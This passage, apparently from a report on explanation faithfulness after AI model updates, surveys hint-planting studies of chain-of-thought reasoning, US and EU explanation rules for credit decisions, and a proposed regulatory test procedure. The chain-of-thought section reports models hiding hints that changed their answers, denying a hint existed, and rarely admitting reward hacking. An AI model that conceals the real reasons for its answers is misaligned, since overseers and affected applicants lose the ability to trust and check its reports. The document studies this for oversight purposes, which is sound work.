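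Long descriptions need the same test. For the new word trained on wrong answers, people could read the description and choose between a fluent answer with a false date and a string of random characters. If most chose the random characters, the developers would learn that the description was misleading despite its score of 127 percent.

The test also has to include cases that separate the possible factors, such as a domestic payment from a new device in the toy fraud example.

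## Whether a language model mentions a new factor in its own account

A language model that explains its own decisions can name any new factor, but it may not give that factor as a reason. Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether new factors appear in this reasoning, researchers have mainly planted a hint in a question and checked whether the model mentions it.

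### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure step by step. The tester asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer. The tester then picks a wrong option at random and asks again with a hint that points to it, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option count:

$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the hinted option, with reasoning that mentions the hint}}{\text{answers that moved to the hinted option}}$$

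Suppose a tester asks 200 questions, 50 answers change when the hint is added, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those. The mention rate is 15/50, or 30 percent. The true rate may be slightly higher, because an unsure model sometimes changes its answer anyway. If 5 of the 50 answers would have changed without the hint, omitting the hint was correct for those 5, and the rate is 15/45, or 33 percent.

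The hint works like a dormant factor, and the tester knows what moved the answer without having to look inside the network.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts, they added biasing features to prompts for hard reasoning tasks, for example by arranging the sample answers in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. This changed the models' answers, but their written explanations didn't mention the features.

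Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. It used six kinds of hint: another person's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata, a leaked grading rule, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. According to Young, Claude mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where reasoning models denied that a question contained any hint, even though the hint had changed their answers.

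Planted hints resemble an input shift, because the model stays the same. Another result from the Anthropic study is closer to a model update. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that score well, and the model can learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Young reports that when this training made models use hints more, they mentioned using them less than 2 percent of the time. This suggests that a retrained model may not report its new reasons unprompted, since training that rewards only the final answer gives it no incentive to do so.

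### How the rates have moved

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. Hints changed 10,276 answers, not counting the visual-pattern hints, which changed very few. The reasoning included an acknowledgment of the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

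Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how they tested models, so it doesn't show that models have become much more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate went from 39 to 74.8 percent. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. Comparisons within Young's study are more reliable, and newer models scored higher in them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B (68.3 percent) scored higher than its older relative QwQ-32B (56.3 percent). The number of parameters made little difference.

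But newer models don't always do better. OpenAI (2026) reported in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that the model's written reasoning was less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The rates also depend on what counts as a mention. Young's main method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. His second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to a professor, and used a panel of judges only if it found none.

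| Hint | Reasoning relies on the hint | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A rule in the automated grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge found that it relied on the professor's opinion only about half the time. In the other cases, a reader could tell that the model had seen the opinion, but not that the opinion had decided the answer.

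A high mention rate also doesn't mean that few decisions go unexplained. The share of all questions on which a model follows a hint without acknowledging it is

$$\text{share of answers the hint moved} \times (1 - \text{mention rate})$$

Hints changed 44.6 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's answers and 22.4 percent of Seed-1.6-Flash's. Qwen's mention rate was 29 percentage points higher, but because it also followed hints more often, both models followed a hint without acknowledging it on roughly 14 percent of questions.

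Most people who receive an explanation see only the final answer, where mentions are much rarer than in the reasoning. With a simple keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and the models were asked only to choose an option. Either way, a bank that shows applicants only the final text would leave out many of the factors mentioned in the reasoning.

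All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so his results may look better than they would for useful factors. He cites a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025), who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. When a lender retrains its model, the new factors will usually improve its predictions, so the figure for helpful hints may be more relevant. But that figure comes from a single model and one kind of puzzle.

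### Factors that nobody states in the question

A hint in a multiple-choice question is easy to notice, but in a bank, a new factor is more likely to arrive in a document the model retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, using 5,000 prompts that revealed something about the user, such as political leaning. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model could learn the user's leaning from a short summary or had to infer it from raw material such as emails. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, a program the model can call to fetch information.

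The researchers used a stricter standard than a mention, requiring the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. All 15 models they tested met this standard less often when the information came from a tool instead of a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The drop from user message to tool ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. A failure to understand the material doesn't explain the drop, because each of the 11 models shown the material alone identified the right preference more than 80 percent of the time.

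In some cases, the model may have left the information out of its explanation because it didn't affect the answer. Answers matched the user's preference in 43 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the condition, and a model that ignored the user and always took the same side would match about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced the number of chance matches by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the information, but they couldn't rule out coincidence in any single answer.

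Telling a model to attribute relevant information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap in omissions between user messages and tools for seven of the 15 models, sometimes only because omissions became more common for user messages. A bank therefore can't assume that a model will list every reason when told to.

Researchers have also found omissions without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistent answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real basis for the answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

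*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searches for factors that a model uses but doesn't mention in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It reports a factor if changing it alters decisions more than chance would explain and the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. Suppose a bank changes one detail in 2,500 applications, and 40 decisions go from approval to refusal while 10 go the other way. If the detail didn't matter, the two numbers should be about equal, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 40,000 tries. The method requires stronger evidence when it tests more factors, because some will look important by luck. With 100 candidates and a 5 percent risk of any false alarm, the chance probability for each factor has to be below one in 2,000, and this result meets that threshold. The method can find only factors that are among its candidates.

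### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the planted-hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network's computation involves far more than a paragraph can hold, so any written account leaves things out. They ran the usual test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80 percent of the relevant reasoning unfaithful. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent of cases in one setting. In those cases, the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

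They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, and $x_h$ and $c_h$ the question and reasoning with the hint added. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

with both averaged over many questions. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Removing the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote under its influence gives 0.35, an indirect effect of 0.25. That reasoning pushes the model towards the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of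 questions.

This is good evidence that the written reasoning often helps produce the model's answer, rather than being added afterward. But if a new factor leads the model to write a harsh assessment of a borrower's debt, and that assessment leads to a refusal, the borrower still doesn't learn about the new factor.

Models may leave some hints out of their reasoning for brevity, and Zaman and Srivastava tested this by sampling the reasoning repeatedly. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90 percent for one model and below 50 percent for the other two. This chance rose steadily with more attempts, which they take as a sign that the model was using the hint all along and only sometimes mentioned it. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markings.

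The rise is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measure has to rise with more attempts whenever a mention is possible. If a model mentions a hint 13 percent of the time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or 89 percent. The judge was also poor. Only 36 percent of the mentions it flagged were real, and false mentions accumulate over repeated attempts too. An applicant normally receives one explanation, so the relevant measure is how often the first explanation includes the factor.

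In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a more practical defence. It asks whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, and its experiments suggest that it might. METR compares written reasoning to a scratchpad that models use for tasks requiring planning or memory. On this view, how often a model mentions a factor should depend on how hard the task is. A model can follow "the answer is C" without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its steps if using a factor takes several calculations.

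That is encouraging for developers who worry about complicated plans, but a new factor in lending is usually simple. A model can lower an applicant's score for using an instalment product without any intermediate steps, so it doesn't have to write the factor down. Even when a model has to infer something first, that doesn't guarantee a mention. In the experiment by Gema and colleagues, models were less likely to acknowledge a preference when they had to infer it.

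### Training models to report their own reasons

If models don't report their reasons unprompted, developers could train them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how the model Qwen3-8B answered with and without them. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what.

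The trained copy got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model. The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time, although about half the answers changed. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model given the same training, reached 58.1 percent. A model therefore seems to have an advantage in explaining itself, perhaps because the copy starts with the same internal representations as the model it explains.

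These predictions are useful because anyone can check them by removing the hint. But all the hints had the same form, so the score doesn't show whether the copy would detect the influence of a professor's opinion or an email. The copy also has to be asked about a particular piece of text, so a bank would have to ask what would happen without the instalment product. It would do that only if it suspected the product or went through every item in the application.

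The same researchers found better evidence that the skill extends to new factors when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its internal features. The training data paired features from a sparse autoencoder with descriptions of the texts that activate them. On features held out from training, the model's descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the existing descriptions of those features. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored only 58.5, so the model had learned to do more than repeat descriptions from its training data.

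Li and colleagues also tested a kind of direction not used in training, the difference between the model's activations on two texts. They scored each description by how well it predicted where the direction would be active, with 1 as a perfect correlation. The average score was 0.45 for held-out features, compared with 0.34 for copying, and 0.32 for the differences, compared with 0.19 for copying. The skill therefore carries over to unfamiliar directions, though the descriptions are less accurate. Someone also has to find the direction first, for example with a crosscoder.

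Other attempts leave it less clear whether models would mention new factors. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on explanations constructed to fit their own predictions. Under the same settings as in training, this raised the faithfulness scores of models with 13 billion parameters by 0.094 to 0.292, depending on the style of explanation. Training on the correct answers alone often raised scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them, so a model doesn't learn to explain itself just by getting better at the task. Another method, verbalization fine-tuning, teaches models to mention when they are exploiting a flaw in their scoring. Zaman and Srivastava consider it unclear how far this generalises, because the tests closely resembled the training data. Work on the problem continued with *Counterfactual Simulation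 Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026).

Model updates are a further difficulty for the approach of Li and colleagues, who keep the model they are explaining fixed and train only the copy. If a bank retrains its lending model, the copy goes out of date, as a surrogate would, and the bank has to train it again on the updated model's responses, including responses to applicants who use the instalment product.

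## What current rules ask of explanations when a model changes

When a bank updates its lending model, it also needs to update whatever explains the model, which takes time and money. The law mostly requires this only indirectly. Some rules entitle a person to accurate reasons for a decision, whichever version of the model made it. Others have companies re-examine a model that has changed, but mainly to check its performance. None of the rules in the table expressly requires a company to test whether its explanations still match an updated model.

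| Rule | What a company must explain | To whom | Must it match the model in use? | Does a model change trigger a new check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit refusals (Regulation B) | The principal reasons for the refusal | The applicant | Yes | No |
| US guidance on bank models (SR 26-2) | Nothing; it covers how banks test and monitor models | – | – | Not automatically |
| EU data protection law (GDPR, Article 15) | How the company used the person's data to reach the result | The person, on request | Yes | No |
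| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person, on request | Implied | No |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | That the system still meets the Act's requirements | Regulators, through documentation | Only in part | Yes, for some unplanned changes |
| US medical devices, change control plans | Planned changes and how the maker will test them | The device regulator | Not specifically | The maker runs tests agreed in advance |

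### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes it with an official interpretation. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that refuses a consumer's completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or say that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks. The lender must include the principal reasons, and telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

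The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, comes close to a legal definition of faithfulness. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant wouldn't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

In the earlier lending example, use of an instalment product caused the refusal, but the refitted surrogate attributed the refusal to debt. Although the model does score debt, a notice that names only debt breaks the rule because it leaves out the main reason.

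Regulation B's duty to explain applies to each refusal, so model updates don't need a special provision. The first notice after an update has to be as accurate as the last one before it. But nobody has to check that accuracy in advance, and the applicant can't check it afterwards, because she receives only one notice and can't run the model on a different version of her application. The lender can, but it has little incentive to search for reasons she might use to contest the decision.

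The rule also doesn't require a full explanation. A lender may list "length of residence" as a reason without stating whether the applicant's residence was too short or how long would have been enough. The CFPB thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A notice can therefore satisfy the rule without being much use for predicting what would get the applicant approved.

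The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The lender may calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it, and after an input shift that choice can change which reasons are reported. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 30 for debt. If the averages during development were 30 and 35, the shortfalls are 10 and 5, so the main reason is income. If the averages for current applicants are 22 and 45, the shortfalls are 2 and 15, so the main reason is debt. The interpretation appears to allow either answer, even though the model is the same.

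Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a traditional scorecard. In a model such as $a + c + 3ac$, the two factors have an extra effect together, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them. A lender may use another method if its results are "substantially similar", but for such a model it isn't clear what they should be similar to.

### Why a standard checklist fails

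Lenders can use sample forms for their notices. The first one in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has 23 fixed reasons, including "length of employment" and "bankruptcy", and a blank line for anything else. None of the 23 covers the instalment product. The closest is probably "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would suggest to the applicant that she should pay off debt.

The appendix states that ticking the closest listed reason doesn't satisfy the duty if the listed reasons are not the factors the lender used. A lender that considers only references from banks, for example, should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". For the instalment product, the lender would have to add a reason to the form or use the blank line.

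It can do this only if someone notices that the form needs a new reason. Suppose a lender's software assigns every input field to one of the 23 boxes. When the lender adds a field and retrains the model, whoever updates the software has to assign the new field to a box, and the quickest option is to pick the one with the closest reason. The lender then breaks the rule every time the new field causes a refusal, even if no one meant to mislead applicants.

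The CFPB applied these principles to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) concluded that lenders must provide the specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complicated for them to identify those reasons accurately. The second circular, released in September 2023 and later printed in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), dealt with checklists. In one of its examples, a model refuses an applicant because of their profession. Telling the applicant that their projected income was insufficient would probably break the rule, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because of its effect on income. Similarly, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

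The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This didn't remove the duty, because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no requirements of their own. The requirement to describe the factors accurately and the warning about the closest box come from the regulation's interpretation and appendix, which remain in effect.

Lenders no longer have the bureau's view of how specific they must be about unusual data. A lender could now argue that "insufficient projected income" adequately describes a refusal based on profession, but that argument seems weak because the appendix treats even bank references and credit references as different reasons.

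Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three changes that took effect on July 21, 2026, none of them to the duty to give reasons. The most important is that the regulation no longer covers disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Accurate notices may matter more now, because a notice is one of the few places where an applicant might learn that a retrained model has started to use a factor that closely tracks race.

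### What US bank regulators expect after a change

Bank regulators focus more on the model than on the letters it produces. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on managing model risk, with SR 26-2. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

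The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts. Reviewers assess the model's design and data, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor whether it continues to perform as expected. The guidance mentions explanations once, in the part on design, where it says that for some models, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory.

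The monitoring part is relevant to dormant factors because it covers changes in products and clients. A lender whose applicants start to use a new instalment product would have a reason to review its model, but the review would look at performance. If people who use the product default more often, the model's predictions will stay accurate, and the lender may find nothing wrong even though its refusal letters still give debt as the reason.

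SR 26-2 has no fixed trigger for revalidating a model. The frequency and scope of model changes are among several considerations that affect when and how thoroughly a bank validates. The closest thing to a trigger is extending a model beyond its original application, when the agencies consider it sound practice to think about further analysis. Using a sterling payments model for euros would probably qualify, but routine retraining on the same kind of customer would not.

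Banks also don't have to follow the guidance. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance won't lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits and is one of the three agencies, puts this slightly more narrowly in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), which says non-compliance "alone" won't lead to criticism. Regulators can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly. A bank that never re-tests its explanations therefore faces no penalty for ignoring SR 26-2, but it still violates Regulation B if it sends applicants false reasons.

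The guidance covers AI models in general but leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to decide on suitable controls for these themselves. The guidance therefore applies to a neural network that scores loan applications, but not to a language model that reads the same applications and writes out its reasons. This gap is unfortunate because the experiments in the previous section suggest that a language model's explanation often omits what changed its answer.

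A bank could still usefully apply SR 26-2 to its explanation system by treating that system as a model, though nothing in the guidance requires this. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Surrogates and programs that calculate SHAP scores arguably fit this definition. The bank could list the explanation system in its inventory of models and validate it separately, comparing its predictions with the underlying model's responses instead of with loan repayments. An update to the underlying model would then change what the explanation system is supposed to predict.

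### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk.

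The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she can see.

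This is a demanding standard. A company can test a statement about how different data would have changed the result, but it has to run the model that made the decision. Someone may ask for an explanation months later, when the company has already retrained the model. In the earlier example of the woman who was told to raise her income, the increase would have satisfied the old model but not the updated one. If the company used the updated model to explain the first refusal, it would wrongly tell her that the increase would not have been enough. To explain what it "actually applied", the company needs to keep the old model or record the explanation when it makes the decision. The ruling doesn't require the company to test its explanations after an update.

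Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when a high-risk AI system contributed to a decision that significantly affects them, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The Act counts assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The right would therefore cover a borrower who was refused a loan, but not a customer whose payment a fraud model blocked.

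Article 86 doesn't specify how closely the "main elements" must match the model's real factors. An explanation that named the wrong factors would hardly be meaningful. But a company might reasonably think it could leave out a factor that affects few people, even though that factor is the main element for anyone whose application it decided.

Under a separate part of the Act, providers must check a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before selling or using it. Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out this conformity assessment themselves. Providers must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that they did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

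The requirements include instructions for organisations that use the system, which must contain information relevant to explaining its outputs where applicable. An update that made this information false could therefore count as a substantial modification. But for systems that continue to learn after release, changes the provider specified at the start don't count. A lender's supplier could describe its regular retraining in the original documents and so avoid a new assessment, even if one round of retraining gave an old factor much more weight.

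The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. An amending law, the 2026 Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on whether a system is classified as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether refused applicants can rely on it before December 2027. Until then, their main EU right to an explanation is the one in the GDPR.

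### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for model updates. A company that makes an AI-based medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the device. According to the FDA's 2024 guidance, the plan includes a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

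For example, a company whose program detects pneumonia on chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol would specify the new data, the test images, and the share of pneumonia cases the retrained program must detect before hospitals receive it. If the program failed the test, the company couldn't release the update under the plan.

None of the three parts is specifically about explanations. The company has to keep users informed about changes to the device, but this doesn't show that the device's heat maps still highlight what the model relies on. Good performance doesn't show this either, since the heat maps in Elangovan and Ting's X-ray study changed even for images that the classifiers got right. A company could include heat map tests in its protocol, but it might meet its performance targets without them.

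The approach could still suit lending. A lender could submit a plan that lets it retrain on new applicants using the same input fields if the explanations pass certain tests, but requires a new review if it adds a field. Agreeing on the tests beforehand would also keep the lender from waiting for the results and then picking the explanation method that makes its model look most stable. The X-ray study found that a model can look more or less stable depending on the method.

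Advance approval can't cover a dormant factor that nobody knows about, because a plan lists only the changes that the company expects. More importantly, both the FDA's plans and the EU's rule on substantial modification apply only when someone changes the system. If a payments company opens an office in Dublin without changing its model, currency can become the main reason for the model's decisions without triggering either one. The American bank guidance is better here because its monitoring covers changes in clients and products, but banks don't have to follow it.

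### Whether regulators should accept less explanation

Some policy advisers think that existing rules already ask too much of complex models. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, list five shortcomings of current explanation methods:

- An explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.
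- A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a broader population.
- No one has a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

They also point out that some model risk requirements set out a process for firms to follow when they change a model, but that it is unclear what counts as a change for an AI model, which may update automatically as new data arrive. A firm that had to validate every nightly update would never finish. But if small updates didn't count, they could add up to a completely different model without triggering the process. For example, a weight that falls by 0.02 a night goes from 3 to 1 in 100 nights. A sensible rule would compare the current model with the last validated version rather than with the previous night's.

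Given these problems, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow some models that don't fully meet their explainability standards. The model would have to perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, with only a limited shortfall in explainability. The bank would also need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, monitoring of outputs, human oversight, and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme situations. If the bank used the model to calculate how much capital it must hold, the supervisor could restrict the model to certain kinds of loan or set a higher minimum for the capital figure.

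Their main argument is that a ban would prevent banks from using better tools to manage risk and serve customers. Kenny and Shah's experiments give this some support, since restricting text classifiers to human concepts lowered accuracy by about 7 or 8 points when the concepts matched their names best. But the loss varies, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Canadian work which found that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones. They suggest that supervisors could make developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under various conditions.

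Others favour stricter rules. Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. *Explainable AI Policy* argues that policymakers should distinguish explanations built into a model from those added afterwards, especially where the stakes are high. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors has published stricter options, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. Insurers could use only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional models. They could also choose a simpler model if the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations.

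An interpretable model has a clear advantage after an update. If a lender makes decisions with a short decision tree and retrains it, the new tree is also the new explanation, so no separate surrogate can go out of date. The advantage shrinks as the tree grows. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once, and a model that needs hundreds of rules may be readable only in principle. Requiring named concepts can also fail if the concept scores contain information that their names don't suggest.

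A more basic problem with the safeguards for less explainable models is that they mostly protect the bank from bad decisions and do little to protect the applicant from false reasons. If the lender's model is right to penalise the instalment product, its outputs can be stable, its losses low and its circuit breakers untripped while every letter gives debt as the reason. A human reviewer who sees only the same explanation is unlikely to notice that it is false.

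Measuring how closely a surrogate fits the model is no substitute. In *Annexe 3*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests using $R^2$ to measure this fit, but warns that surrogates often miss interactions between factors. In the lending example, the surrogate with the wrong weight on debt fitted the model's scores better than the one with the right weight, so a supervisor who relied on $R^2$ would prefer the wrong explanation.

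The best policy probably depends on whether someone is entitled to the reasons. Regulators could reasonably be lenient with a fraud model that only selects payments for investigators, who examine each payment before anyone acts. Leniency is a poor fit for a model that refuses loans, and a US bank supervisor couldn't waive the applicant's right to accurate reasons under Regulation B anyway. A lender should have to use a model that people can read directly for these decisions, or show after each update that the reasons it gives are still the ones that decide applications.

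## How a regulator could test that explanations still match the model

If a lender must show after each update that its stated reasons still decide applications, it needs a test, and the regulator needs a way to check the result. The steps below combine methods from the research into one procedure, which is not an adopted standard.

1. Identify the exact versions of the model and the explanation system.
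2. Draw a random sample of recent cases.
3. Add designed cases that vary factors the explanation doesn't name.
4. Measure output agreement, if the explanation comes from a surrogate.
5. Run intervention tests on both sets of cases.
6. Search the residual for structure.
7. Repeat after every model update and every marked input shift.

### Fixing the versions and choosing the cases

A test result applies only to the versions the regulator tested, so the lender should record which versions of the model and explanation system produced each decision and its reasons. For a language model, the record should also include the instructions and documents the model received. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a company using another firm's model may have these records but not the model's weights.

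The random sample should come from the period since the last change, because output agreement and the failure rate both depend on which cases the model receives. A sample of last year's applicants would include nobody who used the instalment product.

To make a designed case, the regulator can take a real application and change one thing that the explanation doesn't mention. It might add the instalment product, fill in a blank field, or enter a currency that the company has never handled. If the regulator tries every field in turn, it doesn't have to guess which one matters. It should also try some pairs of fields, since two factors can have a joint effect that neither has alone. Where possible, the new values should come from similar applicants, to avoid unrealistic combinations such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job.

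### How many cases to test

Suppose explanations fail in a share $p$ of cases. The chance that $n$ random tests all miss the problem is $(1-p)^n$, so for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the regulator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Share of explanations that fail | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing one | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
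| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many customers the lender has, as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

If a regulator's tests find no failures, that result applies only to the kinds of applications it sampled. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 uses the instalment product, and the explanation fails for half of those who do. The overall failure rate is 0.05 percent, so the regulator would need 5,990 random tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. If nobody uses the product yet, random sampling can't reveal the problem. But the regulator can also add the product to applications itself. If the explanation fails for half of these too, five tests give a 97 percent chance of seeing a failure. Testing 20 fields this way would take only 100 tests.

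The regulator should report the two sets of results separately. Failures among designed cases show that the explanation omits something, but they don't show how many customers the omission affects.

### Running the tests

A regulator can first check how often the surrogate and the model give the same decision, because this is easy to measure. Frequent disagreement shows that the surrogate is a poor explanation of the model, but a surrogate that usually agrees may still give the wrong reasons, as the fraud and lending examples showed.

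For an intervention test, the regulator has to turn the explanation into a prediction it can check. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim directly model-verifiable if running the model on a particular input settles whether the claim is true. "You would have been approved with average debt" meets this standard, but "Debt took 1.28 points off your score" doesn't, at least until the lender specifies what it is comparing the applicant's debt with.

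The refused applicant's explanation fails this test, because the model would still refuse the loan at average debt. To identify the missing factor, the regulator has to change factors the explanation left out. If the regulator removes the instalment product, the model approves the loan.

Models that read text require a slightly different test. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a system that quotes parts of its input as evidence. The researchers run the classifier again on the quoted parts alone, and then on everything else. A regulator could do the same with a language model that reads loan applications, although the model may respond unreliably to a few isolated phrases if it normally reads whole documents.

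*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that works for explanations in any form. An observer tries to predict the model's answers to related questions, with and without seeing the explanation. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. The choice of related questions matters, because an explanation that omits the instalment product can still improve predictions about applicants who don't use it.

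The residual can point to missing factors that nobody thought to vary. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes an audit that first checks whether the numbers add up. That check isn't enough on its own, because the refused applicant's explanation passes it when the residual is listed as "other reasons", even though the debt item is wrong.

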